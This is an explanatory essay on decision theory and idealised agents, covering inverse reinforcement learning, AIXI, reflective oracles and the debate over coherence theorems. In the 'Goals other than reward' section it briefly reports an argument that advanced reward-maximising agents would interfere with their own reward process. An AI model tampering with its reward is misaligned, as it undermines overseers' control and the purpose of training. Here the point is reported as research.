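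An agent that stays in rooms 1 and 2 but leaves room 3 is following the best rule if the rooms are worth 20, 19 and 0. An agent in room 2 could reach room 1 only by spending a minute in room 3. From the next minute on, staying in room 2 is worth 171 in total, while moving to room 1 is worth 162.

The restriction also excludes some sensible agents. A night watchman who has to check all three rooms should keep circling, but no reward for the rooms alone can represent his job. Shah notes that utility functions over states can't capture everything we care about, and sees no reason to assume that an AI system would have one. If we add to each state the time since the watchman last checked each room, circling can be optimal. But if we keep adding information until the state records the entire past, we are back to utilities over histories. We don't even need to record the past if the reward can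 depend on the current action as well as the current room. A reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying then makes circling optimal, and a similar reward exists for each of the other seven rules.

One suggestion in the discussion of Shah's post was to let the agent care about its history, but require that if it prefers state A to state B for one length of time, it never prefers B to A for another. This rules out Dewey's function. Unfortunately, it also rules out a tourist who would rather spend an hour in a small museum than in a large one, but a whole day in the large one.

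### Separating goals from errors

Even when rewards depend only on states, a reward function that gives every state the same reward fits any agent, because every policy then earns the same amount and is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell encountered this problem in 2000, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes Ng and Russell's method as a search for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. By this criterion, if an agent walks to room 3 and stays there, a high reward for room 3 is a better explanation than equal rewards for all three rooms.

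This method assumes that the agent chooses well, but people often choose badly, and in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a person by a pair, a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's reasoning and all of their biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out how much of it comes from the person's goals and how much from their errors.

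Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy. If Maria walks to room 3 and stays there, she may like room 3, or she may hate it and have a planner that sends her there anyway.

Further observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The ambiguities that researchers knew about before are less serious. The choice of scale is as harmless for rewards as it is for utilities. And if an agent always acts optimally, we can learn more about its rewards by changing its surroundings. For example, an agent that settles in room 3 hasn't shown whether it prefers room 1 or room 2, but if we lock room 3 and open a door between the other two, its choice will show which it prefers.

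An AI system that is trying to serve someone can't guarantee a good outcome by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents that don't know the true reward function. An agent's regret is the difference between the reward it could have expected under the best policy and the reward it can expect under its own. Whatever the AI system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the greatest regret possible. If the person's behaviour rules out no reward function, the system can't rule out regret that large.

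### Simplicity penalties

An obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Dewey's function for a chess player would have to specify a move for every position, whereas the goal "win the game" is short. If a short goal correctly predicts thousands of moves, we have learned something about the player. Some formal measures of agency compare descriptions with and without goals in this way.

This idea is harder to make precise than it looks. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Suppose a chess program searches every possible continuation and plays the move that gives it the best result. We can define Dewey's function as "1 for the move that the search recommends, 0 for any other". A full table of its values would be astronomically long, but this definition is hardly longer than a description of the goal and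 the search together. A penalty on length therefore barely distinguishes the two explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this argument. Any correct pair of planner and reward function produces the person's policy, so a pair can't be much simpler than the policy. They describe three absurd pairs that are almost as simple as the policy.

- The planner ignores the reward function and produces the policy, and the reward is always zero.
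- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This is Dewey's function again, with actions in each state instead of whole histories.
- The planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Every sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. A grandmaster who wins most of her games may want to win and be good at chess, or she may want to lose and be so bad at pursuing her goals that she reliably does the opposite of what would achieve them. We can turn the first explanation into the second by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back, which adds almost nothing to the explanation's length. So we can't work out which goal she has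 by preferring the simpler explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a human being is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A realistic account has to state how strong each bias is. In one set of experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes what each person would pay, but to say how much of that is due to bias, we also need to know what they would have paid if they had been thinking clearly.

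People also disagree about what counts as an error. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais choices, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer can't tell from the choices alone whether they are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are close to the minimum complexity and that the mirror images are about as simple as the originals, as long as a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They only conjecture, with informal arguments, that realistic accounts are more complex. The condition about short programs matters because one could invent a programming language in which the correct account of a person is the single symbol 0 and every other account is enormously long. Such a language seems like cheating, but there is no generally accepted definition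 of a reasonable one.

A simplicity requirement rules out more if we fix the planner in advance and require a reward function that is both short and quick to evaluate. Checking whether a finished game is a win is quick, but Dewey's function for the chess program requires a full search at every move. On this test, the chess program has an acceptable utility function and a program that follows an enormous random table of moves does not, so the claim that an agent maximises a utility function could be false. The twitching robot still passes, because "1 for twitching" is about as short and quick as a function can be. We also have to choose the planner, and if we assume that people plan perfectly, we have to treat every blunder as something they wanted.

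People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For example, someone who watches a friend lose at chess assumes that the friend was trying to win. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that no amount of observation could establish them, much as David Hume argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

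## AIXI, a precisely defined agent that no computer can run

Dewey's construction starts with an agent's behaviour and produces a utility function to fit it. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter instead started with a goal, to collect as much reward as possible in a world about which the agent knows nothing in advance. He defined AIXI as the agent that maximises its expected reward in that world. The definition takes only a few lines, and at least one agent provably satisfies it.

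### The definition

1. *Histories.* At each step *t* the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and then receives a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far.

2. *Environments.* An environment ν gives the probability of any sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions. AIXI considers every computable environment, along with those whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, as we approached the number *h*.

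3. *Weights.* Each environment starts with the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, in bits. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore gets eight times the weight of one with a 13-bit program. Adding up the weighted probabilities gives a mixture, ξ:

   ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₜ | *a*₁…*a*ₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(*e*₁…*e*ₜ | *a*₁…*a*ₜ), summed over all environments ν.

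4. *Learning.* After each percept, AIXI multiplies every environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to that percept, and rescales the results.

5. *Choice.* AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total of discounted future rewards according to ξ.

Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers. In one environment, with a 10-bit program, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In another, with a 13-bit program, the rewards swap after two pulls. AIXI has pulled the left lever twice and received 1 each time, which fits both environments, so the first still has 8 times the weight of the second. If we ignore all other environments, the expected reward on the third pull is 8/9 for the left lever and 1/9 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left lever. If it gets nothing, it discards the first environment and pulls the right lever from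 then on.

### Why a best policy exists

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that an optimal policy exists if there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, rewards are bounded, and the discounts add up to a finite number.

Under these conditions, the distant future matters very little. If rewards lose 10 per cent of their value at each step, everything after step 50 makes up about half a per cent of the highest possible total. Some infinite sequence of policies has values that get closer and closer to the highest attainable level. There are only finitely many ways to act at the first step, so infinitely many of these policies share one of them. Infinitely many of those also agree about the second step, and so on. The policy made up of these shared choices agrees with near-best policies for as many steps as we like, so its value reaches the highest level.

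Without discounting, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a button that gives a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* if the agent first presses it at step *t*. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing. If rewards lose 10 per cent of their value at each step, the best time to press is step 4.

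### What a program can approximate

No program can be AIXI, whichever programming language we use to measure simplicity. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If a program could be AIXI, we could write an environment that runs that program alongside the agent. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else.

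This environment is computable, so it starts with some weight *w* above zero, and its weight never falls, because it predicts every percept correctly. AIXI keeps receiving 0, so it eventually expects a value below *w* from its own policy, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. But if this environment is the real one, a single departure from the policy would bring a reward of 1 for ever, so departing is worth at least *w*. AIXI would therefore be choosing the worse option, which contradicts its definition.

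Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. One obstacle is ties between actions, which cause the same problem as the option worth exactly 1/2 did in the search for Maria's utilities. We can avoid this problem by accepting any policy whose value is within a fixed margin of the best.

The other obstacle is that some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify them all. Hutter's original definition for an infinite future counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then rewards of 0 forever, the second action is better under the original definition. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, and it is also easier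 to compute.

| Agent | Best policy | Policy within a fixed margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | At most one level harder than limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition | Not limit-computable for some programming languages | Not limit-computable for some programming languages and margins |
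| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition | At most one level harder than limit-computable | Limit-computable |

"One level harder" means that the policy would be limit-computable for a machine that could solve the halting problem. The abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit-computable, but the theorem proves this only for the original definition and specially constructed programming languages.

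### Beliefs that prevent exploration

AIXI's weights depend on the programming language we use to measure program length. For an observer who only predicts, the choice matters little, because changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this guarantee does not extend to agents.

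Take any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever. Let Hell be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent pulls the left lever, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent pulls the right one. A new mixture gives Hell a weight of 0.5 and ξ a weight of 0.01. Every environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate prior for AIXI.

AIXI now assigns Hell a probability of about 98 per cent. On a scale where 1 means the highest reward at every step, it expects at most 0.01/0.51, or just under 0.02, from the right lever. As long as it expects more than 0.02 from the left lever, it will keep pulling that one, even if the right lever would give a reward of 1 every time. It will also never learn that Hell is imaginary, because Hell and ξ make the same predictions until somebody pulls the right lever.

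Another prior makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. Suppose AIXI lives for 100 steps and has two actions. We can design a language in which every program begins with 100 bits, one for each step, that determine whether the two actions swap their effects at that step. All strings of 100 bits are equally likely, so AIXI expects the same results from either action at every step.

These examples undermine earlier claims that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the reward it would earn across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI gets the highest score when the measure uses the same weights that AIXI uses. Other weights can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and the score of any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum.

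Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If two policies ever act differently in the same situation, then for each policy, some environment leads to that situation and rewards only that policy's choice.

Leike and Hutter themselves call the language behind the indifferent AIXI unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural language, as we saw when Armstrong and Mindermann tried to separate goals from errors. A defender of AIXI would need one to object that nobody would choose such strange languages.

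Another remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes another exploring agent that is limit-computable and whose performance approaches the best possible on average over time. The drawback is that an exploring agent that believes the right lever leads to Hell will sometimes pull it anyway, and that belief might be correct. The AIXI that never explores obeys all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which place no restrictions on what an agent believes about its environment.

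### Utilities without an upper limit

AIXI's total reward can't exceed a fixed maximum, because its rewards and discounts are limited. Without a limit of this kind, the expected utility of an action may not exist. Suppose a gamble has outcomes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and outcome *n* has probability 2⁻ⁿ and utility 4ⁿ. Its expected utility is

½ × 4 + ¼ × 16 + ⅛ × 64 + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + …

which grows without limit. If we double every utility, the new gamble is better whatever happens, but its expected utility is infinite too, so the comparison of expected utilities doesn't favour it. If the odd-numbered outcomes are bad instead of good, the sum becomes −2 + 4 − 8 + 16 − …. Its running total goes from −2 to 2, then to −6, then to 10, and never settles.

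Peter de Blanc (2009) proves in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that an agent like AIXI can't avoid such sums if its utilities are unlimited. He assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a lower bound that a program can calculate from the environment's description. He also assumes that utility depends only on the agent's percepts, and that a program can find percepts with a utility above any given number.

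Some short programs output enormous numbers. As we go through the list of all programs, the largest output so far exceeds any given computable function of our place in the list infinitely often. The lower bounds on the environments' probabilities shrink only at a computable rate, so infinitely many environments have a utility times probability of at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge to a finite value.

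These environments deliver the same percepts whatever the agent does, and they are consistent with everything it has observed so far. Every policy therefore has an infinite or undefined expected utility. If utility also has no lower limit, expected utility is undefined for every policy, and the agent has no basis for choosing among them.

Paul Christiano's impossibility results for unbounded utilities show how hard it is to compare such gambles without calculating expected utilities. Suppose there is an endless series of prizes, and Maria would always rather have a 50% chance of the next prize, and otherwise nothing, than the current prize for certain. (Utilities of 4, 16, 64 and so on have this property.) Let *G* be a gamble that gives her prize 1 with probability 1/2, prize 2 with probability 1/4, prize 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.

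1. Replace every prize in *G* with an even chance of the next prize or nothing. Maria prefers each replacement, so she should prefer the new gamble to *G*.
2. The new gamble gives her nothing with probability 1/2, prize 2 with probability 1/4, prize 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
3. This is just *G* with prize 1 replaced by nothing, so she should prefer *G* to the new gamble.

She can't do both. She could avoid the conflict by denying that a gamble must get better when infinitely many of its prizes get better at once, but this principle is about as plausible as anything in decision theory.

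De Blanc mentions several ways to avoid his result. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its percepts. An uncomputable utility function can also be unbounded and still have finite expectations. (In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, which assigns utilities to propositions, expectations can be computable where utilities are not.) But he suggests the simplest solution may be to bound the utility function, which guarantees that every expected utility exists.

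However, an agent close to the upper limit cares very little about further improvements. Suppose the utility of saving *N* lives is *N*/(*N* + 10 billion), which never reaches 1. Saving 990 billion lives has utility 0.99. The agent would rather do that for certain than take a 98 per cent chance of saving any larger number, because the gamble's expected utility is less than 0.98. Replacing 10 billion with a much larger number would raise the point at which this caution begins, but then small chances of vast benefits would dominate the agent's decisions again, as they did in multifoliaterose's calculation about extinction.

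### Goals other than reward

AIXI is a reward maximiser of the kind that worried Dewey. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that advanced agents of this kind would interfere with the process that provides their reward. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let AIXI maximise other utility functions over histories. An optimal policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines the history's utility as precisely as we like.

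Dewey's function fails this condition if histories never end, because a history can match an agent's behaviour for a million steps and depart from it on the next. We can repair the function by starting with a utility of 1 and subtracting 1/2 if the first action doesn't match, 1/4 if the second doesn't, 1/8 if the third doesn't, and so on. This new function is continuous, and a version of AIXI that maximises it will imitate the agent exactly, whatever it believes about its environment. The generalised AIXI can therefore behave like any computable agent that doesn't act at random.

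Programs that stop producing percepts are harder to deal with, because their probabilities add up to less than 1. The usual interpretation is that the missing part is the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this. They suggest that it may instead represent ignorance, because the program makes no prediction. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability among possible futures, and judges each policy by the distribution that is worst for it. The calculation uses the Choquet integral, which generalises the ordinary average to probabilities that don't add up in the usual way.

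The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In an example from the paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half of the remaining probability goes missing before each reward. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …), or 2/3, so the safe action is better. If it means ignorance, the calculation uses the worst possible future, in which every later reward is 1, the lowest available. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the risky action is better.

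When 0 is the lowest possible reward, the two methods agree, because dying gives the agent the same total reward as living for ever and getting nothing. But if we subtract 1 from every reward, so that they range from −1 to 0, an early death becomes the best possible outcome. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter described this suicidal behaviour in 2016. Adding a constant to the utility of every history doesn't affect an agent's choices, but adding a constant to every *reward* changes the total for long lives more than for short ones.

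Wyeth and Hutter found that if missing probability means ignorance, a program can approach a policy's value from below, provided it can also approach the utilities from below. This isn't generally possible if missing probability means death. The difference modestly favours the ignorance interpretation, but they acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

### Agents that model their equals

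AIXI can learn about an environment if it gives that environment some weight from the start. But no program can compute AIXI, so AIXI may give no weight to an environment that contains a second AIXI. In that case, neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

Game theorists had encountered a more general form of this difficulty. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game and learn about one another. They showed that if each player's beliefs give some probability to what the others actually do, a condition called a "grain of truth", the players' behaviour eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

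Small classes are easy to find. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. If a player is fairly sure that her opponent will first defect in round 10, her best response may be to defect from round 9, and that strategy is also in the class. The class of all computable strategies is much more useful, but a best response to beliefs about all of them need not be computable. If two players try to predict each other by running each other's programs, each program starts a copy of the other, and neither finishes.

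*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein et al., 2015) introduced a device that avoids this regress. A reflective oracle is an imaginary component that any program can consult about any other program, including programs that consult the same oracle. For example, a program can query whether another program will output "left" with a probability above 1/2. The oracle returns yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, and it may return a random answer if the probability is exactly 1/2.

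Random answers let the oracle avoid contradictions when programs query it about themselves. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output "left" than "right", and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A fixed answer of yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs "left" with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. A fixed-point argument shows that some oracle answers all such questions consistently. If a program might never halt, the oracle assigns the probability that it never halts to one of the possible outputs.

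Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used such an oracle to define a class that contains all computable policies and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class. To choose between two actions, an agent consults the oracle about a program that outputs "left" with probability

½ × (value of left − value of right + 1).

If the left action is worth 0.7 and the right one 0.4, this probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent goes left. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer randomly, but either choice is optimal, so the oracle also removes the problem with ties. At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate these agents too.

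The 2016 paper concentrated on agents that use Thompson sampling, and according to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, it didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their own paper, whose authors include Leike and Taylor, supplies one. If the players know the rules of a repeated game and maximise expected utility, their behaviour comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the rules, or even that other players exist, they can use Thompson sampling. The probability that each player is within any given margin of a best response then approaches 1. (When Wyeth announced these results in the forum post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, no journal had published them yet.)

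In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that rational players generally can't learn to play this way. A player has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her, and even a tiny random change in the payoffs would break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it can't include payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also produce exact ties, because it fills in the probabilities of programs that never halt, and these affect what each player believes.

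All these results require the players to consult the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can give different answers where the definition leaves room for choice. Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to justify assuming that separate agents share one. They find the assumption more reasonable for a single agent that uses the oracle to predict both its environment and its own future actions. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture might share something similar.

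## The dispute over coherence theorems

AIXI maximises its expected reward because Hutter defined it that way. According to the argument Shah criticised, we should expect other highly capable agents to maximise expected utility too, because an agent that doesn't will sometimes throw away things it wants. Elliott Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument in three steps.

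1. There are theorems which state that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. People who make the argument call the results in step 1 coherence theorems. The philosopher Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and argues that nobody has proved such a theorem.

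### Paying to go in a circle

The best-known case for step 1 comes from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong. Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person has a slice of mushroom pizza, pays a cent to exchange it for pineapple, then accepts a free exchange for onion and another for mushroom. They now have the slice they started with and one cent less. If they will pay a cent for each exchange, every time around the cycle costs them three cents.

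Philosophers call this a money pump. The strategy of never trading dominates his, since it leaves him with the same pizza and more money. The argument doesn't establish which of his three preferences he should give up, because any consistent ranking of the toppings would prevent the loss.

Yudkowsky applies the same method to beliefs. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails, and weights utilities by these numbers. She will trade one apple for a bet that returns 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands, a certain loss of 0.2 apples, because she values the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples.

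He also builds a money pump against people who make the Allais choices, which violate independence. In his version, Maria prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. She gets nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she gets whatever a switch is set to, either the certain million (A) or the 90 per cent chance of five million (B). The switch starts at A. Before the toss, she pays a cent to move it to B, since this turns a 50 per cent chance of $1 million into a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. If the coin lands tails, she pays another cent to move it back. If she had left the switch alone, she would have been one cent better off on heads and two cents better off on tails.

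This pump works only if Maria doesn't think ahead. If she knows that she would move the switch back, she can see that her first cent buys nothing. She can keep the cent and still violate independence, though she must give up the 45 per cent chance of $5 million that she wanted. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that his demonstrations are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not theorems. He refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real proof.

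### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley reviewed the theorems cited in support of step 1. The most commonly cited, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Dominated strategies appear in neither the axioms nor the conclusion, so deriving step 1 would require a separate proof that an agent who violates any of the axioms is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Savage's theorem would also require such a proof for its own axioms.

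Other results on the list concern beliefs. The Dutch book argument shows that someone whose degrees of belief are not probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, like the bet on the coin above, but it places no restriction on preferences. A theorem by the physicist Richard Cox derives probabilities from conditions on degrees of belief, and it involves neither preferences nor losses.

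The complete class theorem comes closest. It concerns an agent who doesn't know which of several states of the world is the true one. A policy tells her what to do after each possible observation, and each policy has an average loss in each state. One policy dominates another if its average loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Suppose that there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and that the agent may choose between policies at random. Then no policy dominates a policy δ if and only if there are positive probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ for the *n* states such that δ minimises

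*p*₁ × (average loss in state 1) + … + *p*ₙ × (average loss in state *n*).

(If there are infinitely many policies, some undominated ones may be optimal only when we give certain states a probability of zero.)

Suppose a doctor can give a patient a full dose of a drug, half a dose or nothing.

| Policy | Loss if infected | Loss if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 1 | 4 |
| No dose | 9 | 0 |
| Half dose | 6 | 3 |
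| Coin toss between full dose and no dose | 5 | 2 |

The coin toss dominates the half dose, so by the theorem the half dose is not the best policy at any probability of infection. It does better than the full dose only if the probability is below 1/6, and better than no dose only if the probability is above 1/2, so it cannot do better than both. If we reduce the losses from the half dose to 4 and 1, nothing dominates it any longer, and it becomes the best policy for every probability between 1/6 and 1/2.

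To prove this, we plot each policy as a point, with its loss in one state on the horizontal axis and its loss in the other on the vertical axis. Random choices between policies fill in the area between the points. Any policy that dominated the doctor's would lie below and to the left of it. If no policy does, we can draw a straight line through hers with every available policy on or above it, and the slope of the line gives the ratio of the two probabilities.

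The theorem gives the doctor a probability of infection, but it takes the losses in the table as given, so she must already have a utility function. If she can't say whether the side effects of the drug are better or worse than an untreated infection, we can't fill in the table. Thornley points out that the proof then fails, because without the losses we can't plot the points or draw the line whose slope gives the probabilities. The theorem therefore can't show that an agent without complete preferences will follow a dominated strategy.

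Several commenters objected to Thornley's title. One said that you could equally well claim there are no impossibility theorems about voting because real elections don't always meet the theorems' assumptions. Thornley replied that people may call any theorem they like a coherence theorem, but that step 1 is still false. The name matters less than whether further arguments can fill the gap.

### Yudkowsky's attempt to complete the proof

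Yudkowsky tried to do so in the comments. He would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade around the cycle. If an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, since the agent would have no reason to object. He argued that this would establish transitivity and completeness, and that the complete class theorem would supply the rest of the proof, giving at least one coherence theorem.

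Thornley answered that the first pump establishes only that preferences are acyclic, meaning that no chain of strict preferences leads back to where it began, and that transitivity is a stronger condition. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference of any kind between A and C. Her preferences aren't transitive, but they contain no cycle for Yudkowsky to trade her around.

Another commenter described a money pump for an agent who prefers A to B and B to C and is *indifferent* between A and C. She starts with C, pays a dollar for B and another for A, and then accepts a dollar to take C back, which leaves her a dollar poorer. Thornley agreed that this works, but said this is only because an indifferent agent will always accept a dollar to switch, while an agent who can't compare A with C may turn it down.

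The commenter then gave another example, in which the agent is offered a choice between A and C and takes C. She pays a penny to exchange C for B, and another to exchange B for A. She ends up with A but is two pennies poorer, although she could have had A for nothing. Thornley replied that if she knew about these trades in advance, she would see that taking C leads to A minus two pennies, and would choose A at the start.

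But this reply implies that if A costs a penny at the start, she will pay it, because A minus a penny is better than A minus twopence. If A were free and nobody offered the later trades, she might well choose C. She therefore seems to be paying to get rid of options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational but pointed out that it isn't a dominated strategy. He also became less confident that an artificial agent would know all its trades in advance, and accepted that the pump might work on one that didn't.

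Yudkowsky also objected that a rock has no preferences and so never follows a dominated strategy, which hardly refutes the idea of coherence. He asked for a powerful agent that was incoherent and undominated, with an example of what it would actually do. Thornley's answer depends on the difference between being unable to compare two options and being indifferent between them. (We can represent the rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete.)

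### The egg and the wedding album

Suppose Maria has no preference between two jars that each contain ten dollars. If we add a dollar to one, she prefers that one, which shows she was indifferent. Now suppose she also has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, she may still have none. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out. Prasad's agent couldn't compare two certificates because she hadn't yet learned enough, but Maria may know everything about the egg and the album and still have a gap.

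The philosopher Ruth Chang described a possible money pump for such preferences in 1997. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. Maria prefers A to A− but can't compare B with either.

1. Maria has A and can exchange it for B. She has no preference, so she might accept.
2. If she accepts, she can exchange B for A−. She again has no preference, so she might accept again.

She would then have A−, although she could have kept A. But her preferences don't force her to make either trade, and Thornley proposes that an agent can prevent the loss by never taking an option she likes strictly less than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, once Maria has traded the egg for the album, she won't trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. She keeps the album, and she preferred none of her other options to it.

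Thornley also proves that the policy never requires Maria to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming and that she can predict her later choices. Suppose the policy did require it. She has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because B is worse than A, so she has to take C even though she prefers B. But then C is also worse than A, by transitivity. Maria would have foreseen that both options at the second step were worse than A, so she would have kept A.

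Another commenter found that the policy needs a qualification. Suppose Maria turns down a guaranteed £50 for a lottery ticket with an even chance of £200 or nothing. The ticket loses, and someone offers her £49 for it. Under the original policy, she should refuse, because £49 is worse than the £50 she turned down. Thornley therefore restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

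In 2019, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth suggested a simpler policy of trading only for something strictly better. This protects Maria from Chang's pump, but it fails if she has the egg and someone offers to swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. She refuses the first trade, so she misses the dollar.

### Gustafsson's pumps

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that a rational agent can't use a policy like Thornley's. He starts from decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Maria can no longer reach the egg at the second step, so it is irrelevant that she once had it. She has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she may rationally take either.

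But taking the egg minus a dollar completes an irrational sequence, and Gustafsson holds that any irrational sequence contains at least one irrational choice. Since Maria's second choice was rational, her first must have been irrational. She should not have given up the egg when doing so led to a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Gustafsson uses this requirement to construct a longer sequence in which incomplete preferences *force* an agent into a loss.

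Separability is attractive because it resembles the advice to ignore sunk costs. But one of Thornley's commenters gave an example in which it seems too demanding. Suppose someone can't compare apples with bananas. She can have a banana now, or move on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana. On Gustafsson's view she has to take the banana now, in case she later chooses the worse one. It seems more sensible to let her move on and take the apple.

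Thornley replies that Gustafsson wants to show what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI rests on the prediction that no advanced agent's choices will depend on options it can no longer reach. An agent that remembers what it turned down and follows the policy would be a counterexample, and it would have an obvious reason to follow the policy. But as another commenter noted, remembering every rejected option takes up memory that the agent might put to better use.

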